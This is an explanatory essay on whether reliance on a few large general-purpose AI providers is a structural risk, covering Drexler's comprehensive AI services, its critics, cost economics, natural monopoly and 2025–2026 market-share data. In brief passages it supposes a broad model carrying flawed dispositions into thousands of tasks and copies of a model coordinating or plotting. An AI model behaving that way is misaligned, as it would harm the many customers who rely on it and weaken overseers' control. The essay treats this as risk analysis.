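# Do large general-purpose AI providers pose a distinct structural risk?

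## What is the worry about large AI providers?

A large general-purpose AI provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains or runs AI models that can do many unrelated kinds of work, and sells access to them. A single model can translate a letter, summarise a court judgment, write software and answer a medical question, and other businesses build products on it. Some people who study AI risk worry that if one broad system does most jobs more cheaply than many narrow ones, much of the economy could come to rely on a few such systems without anybody planning it. Any flaw in those systems, or in the people in charge of them, would then have effects almost everywhere. The economist Robin Hanson gave the clearest short statement of this worry in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), though he was reporting a dispute between other people and was sceptical of the worry himself.

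### How one model comes to do many jobs

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training process adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. In the 2010s, a developer who wanted a new ability usually trained a new model for it, so recognising faces and translating French, for example, required separate networks.

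Foundation models depart from that practice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting the model is far cheaper. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiological images, to improve it at one task. Often a written instruction is enough. Running the trained model is called inference, and each question requires new computation that somebody has to pay for.

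Most customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers rather than running their own copy, so the provider can choose to cut a customer off, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and alter it.

### What makes a risk structural

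People discussing AI risk used to divide harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses the technology to do damage, for instance by faking a recording of a politician. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the final cause of harm, the culpable user or the faulty machine, when many earlier causes led up to it. They wanted to add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people act, and how existing incentives shape the technology.

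Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Railway schedules interlocked, so a government that mobilised its army had to do it quickly and completely. On one prominent interpretation, this pressure helped cause and widen the war, although historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

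A rough test for structural risk is whether changing the behaviour of one person or company would reduce the danger much. If it wouldn't, the causes are mostly structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The test doesn't draw a sharp line. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns that defining structural risks as those where structural causes are especially important produces a category with vague boundaries.

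Reliance on a few AI providers fits the description of a structural risk fairly well. Each customer who picks the best and cheapest service chooses sensibly, and one customer's refusal changes almost nothing for the rest. The fit is imperfect because the eventual harm would probably come from a model that behaves badly, which looks like an accident, or from a person who abuses control of it, which looks like misuse. The concentration of providers determines how far that harm spreads and whether anyone has an alternative.

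### Drexler's picture: many services, no single machine

In 2019, it was an open question whether AI would produce such a structure at all. Much of the writing on advanced AI described a single agent with its own goals that would improve itself until it had outstripped everyone. Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought this picture came from modelling AI on a mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed describing AI systems by the services they provide. A service in his sense does a bounded job with bounded resources. A translation system with superhuman skill and detailed knowledge of engineering and history would still be a service, because it only translates.

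Together, such services can amount to general intelligence because one of them is building new services. Drexler pictured the range of possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it, with broader services as larger tiles. When a task falls into a gap, a service that builds services makes a tile to fit, which takes some data and computing the first time. Even small tiles can therefore cover the whole space. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and held that it would be general artificial intelligence, without the assumption that there must be a single agent behind it. He also thought it safer, partly because people can monitor what passes between services even when they can't see what happens inside one.

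Drexler expected fairly small tiles because of the division of labour. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and in parallel, because these bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, and a chemical company would gain little by merging the day-to-day work. He expected the same of machines. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote, and he predicted diminishing returns from stretching one system across the full variety of human knowledge.

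One of his examples was a translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts came to specialise in different parts of the work during training, without anyone assigning their specialities. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, but poor evidence that specialists will be in separate systems, let alone separate companies, since all of these experts were inside one model.

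Drexler thought that how tasks are divided is only loosely connected to how organisations are divided, and he did not promise a world of many small firms. Independent groups in companies and universities were doing AI research in 2019, and he thought they could continue even as AI automated more of it. But he also thought automation would probably add to the advantages of private tools and large corporate resources, and that if progress accelerated steeply, the leader could get so far ahead that strong capabilities would in effect be concentrated in one place. He did not say which arrangement is better. A central developer gives policymakers something to control, while dividing complementary capabilities among organisations makes them depend on one another and lets them see one another's work.

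### The objection that unified systems work better

Two AI safety researchers who read the report doubted that AI services would stay narrow. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of the report, based his doubt on the history of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Engineers used to build vision systems in separately designed stages, but training a single network to go from raw image to final answer worked better. The same happened in language processing. Shah accepted that collections of services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

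Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. For example, to write the essay he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and revised as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and a writing service. He thought that insisting on modules whose roles and connections people can understand would lose out to letting the training process find its own arrangement, though he did not object to modules in general.

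Ngo's argument most relevant to providers starts from the observation that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services turn out to need the same faculties, he argued, unifying them would probably be more efficient, and more efficient still if the unified system could learn new tasks without retraining. Economists call this kind of saving an economy of scope, meaning that producing several things together costs less than producing them separately. Neither critic offered measurements, and both focused on what kind of AI system would prevail, saying little about what kind of company would own it.

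### Hanson's "lumps"

Hanson restated the dispute in economic terms. In Hanson's reading, both sides agree that the connections between services are easier to see and control than their insides, but disagree about whether efficiency creates large natural "lumps". A lump is a service that does a wide range of tasks, would be much less efficient if split into many services, and should frighten people "if driven by the wrong values".

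Hanson compared this worry to a much older one. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and many people still distrust big companies, whose dealings are harder to see and less restrained by competition. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were repeating two familiar mistakes. They overestimated how easily firms grow huge and how easily anyone can build large software without internal structure. He noted that even the best learning systems of the day had plenty of structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need more. He thought anyone who fears large AI firms should begin with the other things that make technology companies big, such as the fixed cost of complying with regulation.

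His definition describes many tasks bundled into one service, but the worry is about power concentrated in a few companies. One doesn't imply the other, since twenty rival companies could each offer a model that does everything, and a single company could own a thousand narrow services. An argument that broad services lead to dependence on a few providers therefore also needs a reason to expect few suppliers.

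### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 was translating, summarising, conversing and writing code. Drexler reviewed his report that year and conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many distinct ones. He had also argued in 2019 that packing every ability into one agent would make it needlessly complicated. He judged that this argument was significantly weakened, though not defeated, because one system could evidently hold very broad abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought.

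He still held that people specialise a general model through fine-tuning and instructions before using it, because the specialised version performs better, costs less and behaves more reliably. He expected the leading services to combine several models, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single all-purpose agent would be more valuable or safer.

This defence is reasonable as a description of how people use AI, but it is less reassuring about providers. If a hundred specialised services are built on one base model, the company that trained that model has influenced all of them. Matthew Barnett drew that conclusion in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He argued that high training costs would limit the number of firms training base models to a few, and that problems in those models might carry over to the models built on them, though he thought the same concentration could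 make AI development easier to control.

In the discussion under Barnett's post, one commenter argued that AI was already heading towards a single unified entity, because every copy of ChatGPT had the same memories and much the same values, and the field had settled into three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies did not plot or coordinate, and that its values shifted somewhat with its instructions. They were partly disagreeing about what "unified" means. The worry about large providers does not depend on copies coordinating, because copies that never coordinate will still share whatever dispositions their common training gave them.

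### The four claims inside the worry

The worry bundles together four claims, and the evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

1. Efficiency favours a few broad services. This needs both breadth and fewness. Economies of scope might supply the breadth. For fewness the usual argument is the cost of training: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that only well-resourced organisations can create leading foundation models, which keeps the number of such models small, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that the models need repeated use to justify what they consume.

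2. Splitting a broad service is costly. If Ngo is right about shared faculties, the savings that attract customers to a broad service are the same savings that a split would throw away. But customers might also stay with a provider out of habit, or because moving is a nuisance, and then a split could cost society rather little. Cheap splitting would leave the danger with a ready cure.

3. Breadth makes a service's values, and control of its provider, matter more. A translation model with a bad disposition produces bad translations. The same disposition in a broad service turns up in thousands of kinds of work at once, much as a manufacturing defect in a common part can affect many makes of car and aircraft, the comparison that Bommasani and colleagues use. Values and control can fail separately. A well-meaning company may release a model with dispositions it failed to notice, and a model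 that faithfully does what its controllers want is only as safe as they are. Drexler, in 2023, expected the main threat to come from people who act irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power.

4. This is something other than the old monopoly problem. Here the sources disagree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already listed monopolistic markets among the structural harms AI might bring, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* treats errors that pass from one model into many products as an example of the quality problems that monopoly produces. Hanson's framing points the other way, since he separates size that comes from efficiency from market power and collusion. Suppose a provider sold its service at cost, colluded with nobody and treated every customer alike. A competition authority would have little to object to, and a flaw in the model's values would still reach every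 customer. More competition might have given those customers somewhere else to go, however, so the two problems are hard to pull apart in practice.

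## Is one general model cheaper than many specialised ones?

Whether one general model is cheaper depends on which costs a company pays once and which it pays again with every use. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a company pays for pre-training a foundation model once, for fine-tuning it once per area of application, and for inference with every request.

### What a provider pays for

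Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the cost of a training run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. The 2030 figures come from a scenario in which developers use about 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, which they may decide is not worth the money.

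Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the third quarter alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Research spending includes failed experiments and work on models that are not yet on sale, so it overstates the cost of any one model. But it doesn't rise when another customer signs up, so economists would call it a fixed cost.

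Each customer costs less to serve when there are many. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory for every token. According to Matsuoka, this reading limits output, rather than the arithmetic. If requests from many people arrive together, the chip can read the weights once and use them for the whole batch. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million tokens of output cost from $0.21 to $15.25 on identical chips, depending on how busy the chips were.

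Idle time also raises the hardware cost of each token. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that $30,000 of hardware can run gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 220 tokens a second and produce 139.4 million tokens a month, which works out at eight hours a day for 22 days. Running day and night, the same machines would produce about four times as much for the same purchase price. A provider with customers in every time zone can keep its machines busy for more of the day than an office can.

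### Scale, scope and natural monopoly

Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If customers use 100 trillion tokens over the model's life, the development cost is $10 per million tokens and the total is $12. If they use ten times as many, the total falls to $3. Economists call it an economy of scale when average cost falls as a producer makes more of the same output. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists this scalability as one of AI's defining economic features. In this simple example, the average cost can't fall below the $2 running cost, so most of the benefit comes from early growth in use.

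The savings that Ngo expected from unified systems are economies of scope, which exist when producing two things together costs less than producing them separately. If C(a, b) is the cost of producing an amount a of translation and an amount b of computer code, there is an economy of scope when C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b). Korinek and Vipra expect this saving to be very large for foundation models because one model can copyedit, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice, but they give no measurements of what separate models for those jobs would cost.

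A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. The exact condition is subadditivity. Write C(q) for the lowest cost of producing an output q. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms, and likewise for three or more. With a fixed cost F and a constant cost c per unit, one firm pays F + cq, and two firms pay 2F + cq however they share the customers. The second firm always adds F. When there are several products, q is a list of quantities, and one way to divide it is to give all the translation to one firm and all the coding to another. Economies of scope are therefore part of the test.

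A market can pass this test even if a second firm would add very little to the total cost. If F is $1 billion and serving everyone costs another $99 billion, a second firm raises the total by 1%. The test also assumes that the firms sell the same thing, and leaves out what customers gain from having a choice.

### Barnett's trillion-dollar tasks

Barnett's 2023 update of Drexler's picture uses invented figures to show how reuse can favour a general model. In the example, automating any task separately costs $1 trillion, whether the task is translating, stacking boxes or driving. A general model costs $999 billion to create and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. For one task, both routes cost $1 trillion. For 100 tasks, separate automation costs $100 trillion, while the general model costs about $1.1 trillion.

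| Arrangement | General models | Individual tasks | Total for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | none | 100 × $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| One general provider | $999 billion | 100 × $1 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Two general providers that divide the tasks | 2 × $999 billion | 100 × $1 billion | about $2.1 trillion |

A second general provider adds $999 billion and nearly doubles the bill, so the market in the example is a natural monopoly. But replacing 100 separate systems with one general model saves far more, almost $99 trillion. The example is therefore a much better argument for broad models than for having only one company that makes them.

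The comparison also depends heavily on the price of a specialised model. If each one cost $11 billion, the general model would be only slightly cheaper at 100 tasks, at $1.099 trillion compared with $1.1 trillion. At 50 tasks, it would cost nearly twice as much as the specialised models. Barnett thought specialised models were expensive because good performance had come to require enormous amounts of computing. He accepted that training a new model for each task could make sense when budgets were tiny, as they mostly were in 2018.

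Barnett used the example mainly to argue that automation could spread through the economy quickly, because once somebody has paid the $999 billion, every other task is cheap. His case for few providers also needed the claim that a firm even a hundredfold behind the leader would get practically none of the market. That holds only if customers want the best model for most of their work, and many may be content with one that is good enough.

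### What Korinek and Vipra derived, and what they saw

The same two economists had published the first version of their analysis, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, in September 2023. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends strongly towards natural monopoly, because fixed costs are high, running costs are low, and data, chips and skilled engineers are scarce. In a footnote, they noted that a single producer would be best if only production costs mattered, since training several large models to do the same tasks duplicates the expense. They expected intense competition among less capable models, because older or smaller models need fewer chips and less rare expertise.

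The evidence available in 2023 fit the theory. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead, and a large group of weaker models, many of them open-weight, competed behind it.

Fourteen months later, in November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people judge which of two models gave the better answer. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce and noted that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

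They kept the derivation all the same, as a claim about where the market might go. A condition in Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, a theoretical paper about firms that replace staff with AI, helps to explain why. In their model a supplier trains a model only if

(price − running cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost,

where usage is an expected total, discounted because later revenue is worth less. Rivals who share the customers each have less usage with which to cover the same training cost. If competition also pushes the price down to the running cost, the left side is zero and nobody recovers the training cost at all. The pricing that Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 therefore cannot last unless investors keep paying in the hope of later profits. They compare it to the early years of online platforms, when many firms lost money until a shake-out left one or a few.

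How many firms survive depends on whether the spending needed to keep up grows faster than the margin earned from customers. Suppose AI companies together earn $60 billion a year more from customers than it costs to serve them, and each frontier developer has to spend $10 billion a year to keep up. There is room for six developers. If the required spending triples the next year while the margin doubles, there is room for four, and after another such year for two. If the margin triples as well, there is still room for six. These numbers are invented too, but the tripling is in line with an estimate, cited by Korinek and Vipra, that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They say this growth pushes the industry increasingly towards natural monopoly, while improvements in what AI can do offset that push by enlarging the market, and that it is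 unclear which will grow faster.

This conclusion is more cautious than the one from 2023 and deserves more weight, because the authors reached it after watching the market move against their first forecast. They also found some forces weaker than on older platforms. For instance, a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is worthless without other people on it. But they added a force that the older platforms lacked. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and so might extend its lead.

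The formula doesn't show a problem with the whole approach, which is that developers choose how much to spend on a frontier model, whereas the cost of a bridge depends mostly on the river. Developers spend much of that money to beat one another, so a lone provider might spend far less. Some of the saving from having one provider would then come from slower progress rather than greater efficiency.

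### When a specialised model pays

General models also have a cost disadvantage. A model built to handle any request has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but much of the work done alongside it is narrow and repetitive. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, gives the example of a guard, a model that sorts each message into one of a fixed set of categories. It also cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Barnett made the same point in 2023 and expected companies to compress their fine-tuned models as much as they could while keeping performance acceptable.

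Prices reflect the difference. *SpecEvo* (2026), which tests a way of combining large and small models in scientific searches, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at $10.00 per million output tokens and a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, at $0.30. However, these are list prices rather than costs, and OpenAI also has to recover some of its training costs from the $10.00.

Some large models save computing by using only some of their parameters for each token, much like the translation system in Drexler's report. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, uses only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. All the parameters still take up memory, though, and Matsuoka estimates that one copy of such a model fills roughly ten Nvidia H100 chips.

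Whether a specialised model is worth making depends on how much work there is for it. Suppose it costs $1 million to make and saves $2 per million tokens compared with the general model. The savings cover the cost after 500 billion tokens ($1 million ÷ $2 per million tokens). A company that uses a billion tokens a day would recover the cost in 500 days, but one that uses ten million a day would need about 137 years. Specialised models therefore suit large, steady, repetitive jobs, while the many occasional jobs go to the general model, whose development is already paid for.

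This calculation changes over time because general models get cheaper while the specialised model's owner is still recovering the cost of building it. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release. If the general model in the example cost $3 per million tokens at the start and the specialised model $1, a 92% cut would lower the general model's cost to $0.24, making it cheaper than the specialised one. Better chips and software may make the specialised model cheaper too, but its owner cannot count on the savings staying the same for 500 days.

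A specialised model can also cost far less than $1 million to make. If it costs $10,000, the break-even point in the example drops to 5 billion tokens. One cheap method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Matsuoka estimates that distillation and further training of open-weight models can now reproduce the abilities of the previous generation of frontier models for about a fortieth of the cost of a frontier training run. In his scenario, that cost falls towards $5 million by 2030, while the frontier run becomes thousands of times more expensive.

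*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites 2023 research in which small models trained on the outputs of larger ones did well on general questions but lacked the larger models' breadth and depth. That is a serious flaw if the small model is meant to compete with a general one, but a minor one if it only has to sort messages. Distillation also requires someone to train the large model first. If most customers move to cheap copies, the developer of the original has less revenue to pay for the next one.

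The remaining question is how much extra breadth is worth. Drexler predicted diminishing returns, which seems plainly right for many jobs. A buyer who wants a model to sort parking permits gains nothing from its knowledge of organic chemistry. Barnett thought the value of breadth varied by task. An AI chief executive might benefit from being more general than any human, whereas acceptable translation would need much less breadth. Breadth also has option value, because a business that doesn't know what it will ask of a model next month may prefer one that can probably do it.

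### Do small models match large ones?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare small models with larger ones at particular tasks. One such task is choosing software tools, a common step for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a job over many actions. *Exstill* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to choose from more than ten thousand tools, outperformed one with 402 billion on a benchmark built from real programming interfaces. It also cites Belcak and colleagues' estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open agent systems made to large models. That estimate is a judgement, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that replaced the calls and checked the finished work.

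In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) tested nine very small open-weight models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 1,085 multiple-choice questions across 16 topics. He then fine-tuned some of them within the compute limits of a single modest chip, and some became usable as local experts for structured, narrow work. He judged the models by whether an ordinary institution could choose, check and adapt them, not by whether they matched a frontier model's generality. Multiple-choice questions, which need only a one-letter answer, are also about as well-defined as a language model's tasks get.

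*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) studied relation extraction, which means finding statements in a text such as who works for whom. After tuning, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 0.828 out of 1 on seven general benchmarks, against 0.844 for the best model six times its size. It took about 22 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. According to the paper's title, small models rival frontier ones, but the frontier models in that comparison worked "zero-shot", without any worked examples, while the small ones had been trained for the task. The comparison is a fair test of what a customer could buy off the shelf, but it is less informative about what a large model could do with the same preparation. The paper also did not test its specialised models outside their own domains.

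The title of *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (2026) also refers to cases in which small models outperform large ones. The paper compares models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters on five tasks, and criticises earlier studies for lacking a consistent way to make such comparisons. It ranks models by a ratio of performance to efficiency, so a small model can score higher than a large one while giving worse answers. Such a model may be exactly what a business wants for routine work, but it would be a poor choice in a hospital.

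These studies provide good evidence that a tuned small model can equal or beat a much larger one when the task is narrow, the format is fixed and success is easy to check. They provide only weak evidence about the economy as a whole, because researchers who set out to show what small models can do naturally pick tasks of that kind. The studies include very little open-ended work, where Shah and Ngo expected unified systems to win. They also compare models by size more than by breadth. The 8-billion-parameter tool chooser was a general language model before it was specialised, so its success is partly due to general training.

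Combining general and specialised models may be cheaper than using either alone. In *SpecEvo*, small models do the routine search and a frontier model occasionally redirects it. This cut the cost of model use by about 50% to 71% compared with most of the alternatives tested, even though the system often used more tokens in total. The frontier model did a smaller share of the work, but the system still needed one.

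### Where the cost argument applies

The argument for natural monopoly is strongest for training frontier models, because each additional developer repeats a very large expense to build a model that can serve an almost unlimited number of tasks. That does not mean the market cannot support the duplication. Six developers may all survive if customers pay enough. Once an ability is no longer at the frontier, others can reproduce it for a small fraction of the original cost.

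Serving a trained model costs less per token when the machines are busy, but a firm does not need much of the market to keep them busy. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) calculates that running Mixtral, an open-weight model, on one's own hardware becomes cheaper than paying for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at around 1.5 to 2 requests per second. The comparison ignores differences in quality, and providers' discounts for bulk or repeated requests would raise the threshold. Many companies could reach even several times that traffic, so the market has room for many efficient sellers wherever the weights are available.

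Established sellers have an advantage in serving, though it has little to do with subadditivity. Matsuoka calculates that a newcomer buying chips in 2026 faces 3.2 times the cost of a company that has already recovered the cost of its older chips. This can keep newcomers out, but several companies own such chips, and in his model the advantage shifts from one to another as each generation of hardware ages.

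*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the market will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers and prices close to those of a commodity. The comparison is apt, but it may not support that prediction for the whole market, because only part of the electricity industry is competitive. Many power stations can compete to generate electricity, while the local wires are a natural monopoly because nobody would build a second set down the same street. Serving open-weight models is like generation, and training frontier models is more like running the wires, except that several companies have so far been willing to build competing models.

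The cost argument is weakest for applications, the products that people use. Each hospital application costs money to adapt, whoever owns the base model, and the useful data usually belongs to the hospital. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* observes that OpenAI would have to pay for such data if it wanted to provide healthcare itself. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms that use AI pay by the job and bear none of the training cost directly, so a small firm can use the same model as a large one. These costs don't require one company to sell both legal research and holiday planning. Thousands of separate companies could sell such products efficiently, and most could still depend on models that a handful of developers trained, or on smaller copies of those models.

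## Is the AI market settling on a few providers?

If the cost argument is right, a few companies will train the most capable models while many more sell older models, cheap copies and applications. The market roughly fit that pattern by late 2026. Three American developers received most of what businesses spent, but their ranking kept changing, and the best open-weight models were only months behind.

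### Whom businesses pay

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI figures add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of customers paid for AI at all, so at least 28.6% of customers, about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

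Spending is much more uneven than these customer counts suggest. The top 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A typical business in the top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32. Only a narrow part of the economy relied heavily on these providers in 2026, as measured by spending.

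The ranking also depends on the question firms are asked. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 firms named their main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic.

The most detailed estimates of spending shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its annual report, *2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. It also estimates shares of spending on APIs, through which a company's own software sends requests to a model. Anthropic had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These figures deserve some caution because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, though they agree with Ramp's on which two companies lead.

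None of these sources covers people who use a chatbot at home, where the shares may be quite different.

### How concentrated is that?

Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and in general n equal firms score 10,000/n. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the index barely changes when a tiny firm enters. Menlo's API shares give these results:

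| Provider | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| All others | 12% | 0 to 144 | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| HHI | | 2,770 to 2,914 | | 4,067 to 4,092 |

The ranges in the fourth row run from assuming that many tiny firms share the rest of the market to assuming that one firm holds all of it. Either way, the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized firms to about two and a half in one year.

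The same calculation on the VentureBeat survey gives an HHI between about 1,770 and 2,420, depending on which providers account for the remaining third of the answers. That is much less concentrated, but the survey counts each responding firm once, however much it spends.

The index also describes the market at a single moment. It would be the same whether one company leads for thirty years or the lead changes every year. Google's API share fell by more than half in a year, so a high index does not mean that every large firm is secure.

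### New models and new leaders

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly positions in the market change. It uses company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and data on the use and prices of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. A 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data and reports the same patterns of entry, falling prices and turnover.

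During 2025 the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations that had made them rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the new organisations published their models' weights. By December there were 75 creators of open-weight models and 10 creators of closed models, a figure unchanged since April. It was therefore easy to enter the market with an open-weight model, but entry by creators of closed models had stopped, at least for those eight months.

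The leading provider on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic handled about half of all tokens early in the year, Google overtook it by midyear with just over 40%, and xAI took first place after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. The most popular models changed even faster. The top ten in December 2025 had about 60% of use, and none of them had existed that February.

However, much of this turnover happened within the same companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly changed. The pattern seems fairly general. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models. Customers may be loyal, or the market may just have been growing so fast that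 a new model could succeed without taking anyone's customers. On OpenRouter, for example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew mostly through new use.

By the end of the study, competition had cut the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 because they kept moving to better models, and developers earned their money on the new abilities.

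Demirer and colleagues also calculated the HHI for separate kinds of work. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the score of a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The combined score for all work was much lower because different companies led in different fields. An index for the whole market can therefore hide heavy reliance on one provider within a profession.

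OpenRouter's users are not typical of businesses in general. Most are young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent use, with role-play among the next largest categories. People who expect to switch models also have a good reason to use a service that makes switching easy, so the data probably overstate how readily an ordinary business would move. The data are also going out of date. OpenRouter processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, but by September 2026 AI agents alone were using 131 trillion there every week, according to Menlo Ventures, which has invested in OpenRouter.

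### Do customers rely on one model?

A market with several providers offers little protection if each customer depends entirely on one of them. The Azure records, which run to June 2025, suggest that many did. Just over half of the companies used a single model in a given month, down from over three-quarters in mid-2023. Most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one. The researchers concluded that these companies were usually trying out the other models rather than dividing their work among them.

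Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found what looks like the opposite. The two coding apps and two chat apps he examined on OpenRouter all used a mix of models. Users of the coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek's models.

The two findings are compatible. Each user of an app like Cline can choose a model, so variety across the app doesn't show that any one user uses several models. In the Azure records, nearly all the widely used models in that period came from OpenAI. A company that used three of them still depended on one provider, and a company that used one may have been buying Claude somewhere else. Ramp's figures are better because they cover payments to any provider, and they show that paying both leaders had become common by late 2026. They don't show how much a company used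 each provider, or whether it could have moved everything to the other one in an emergency.

### Open-weight models are close behind but earn little

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, might limit what the leading providers can do if they are good enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

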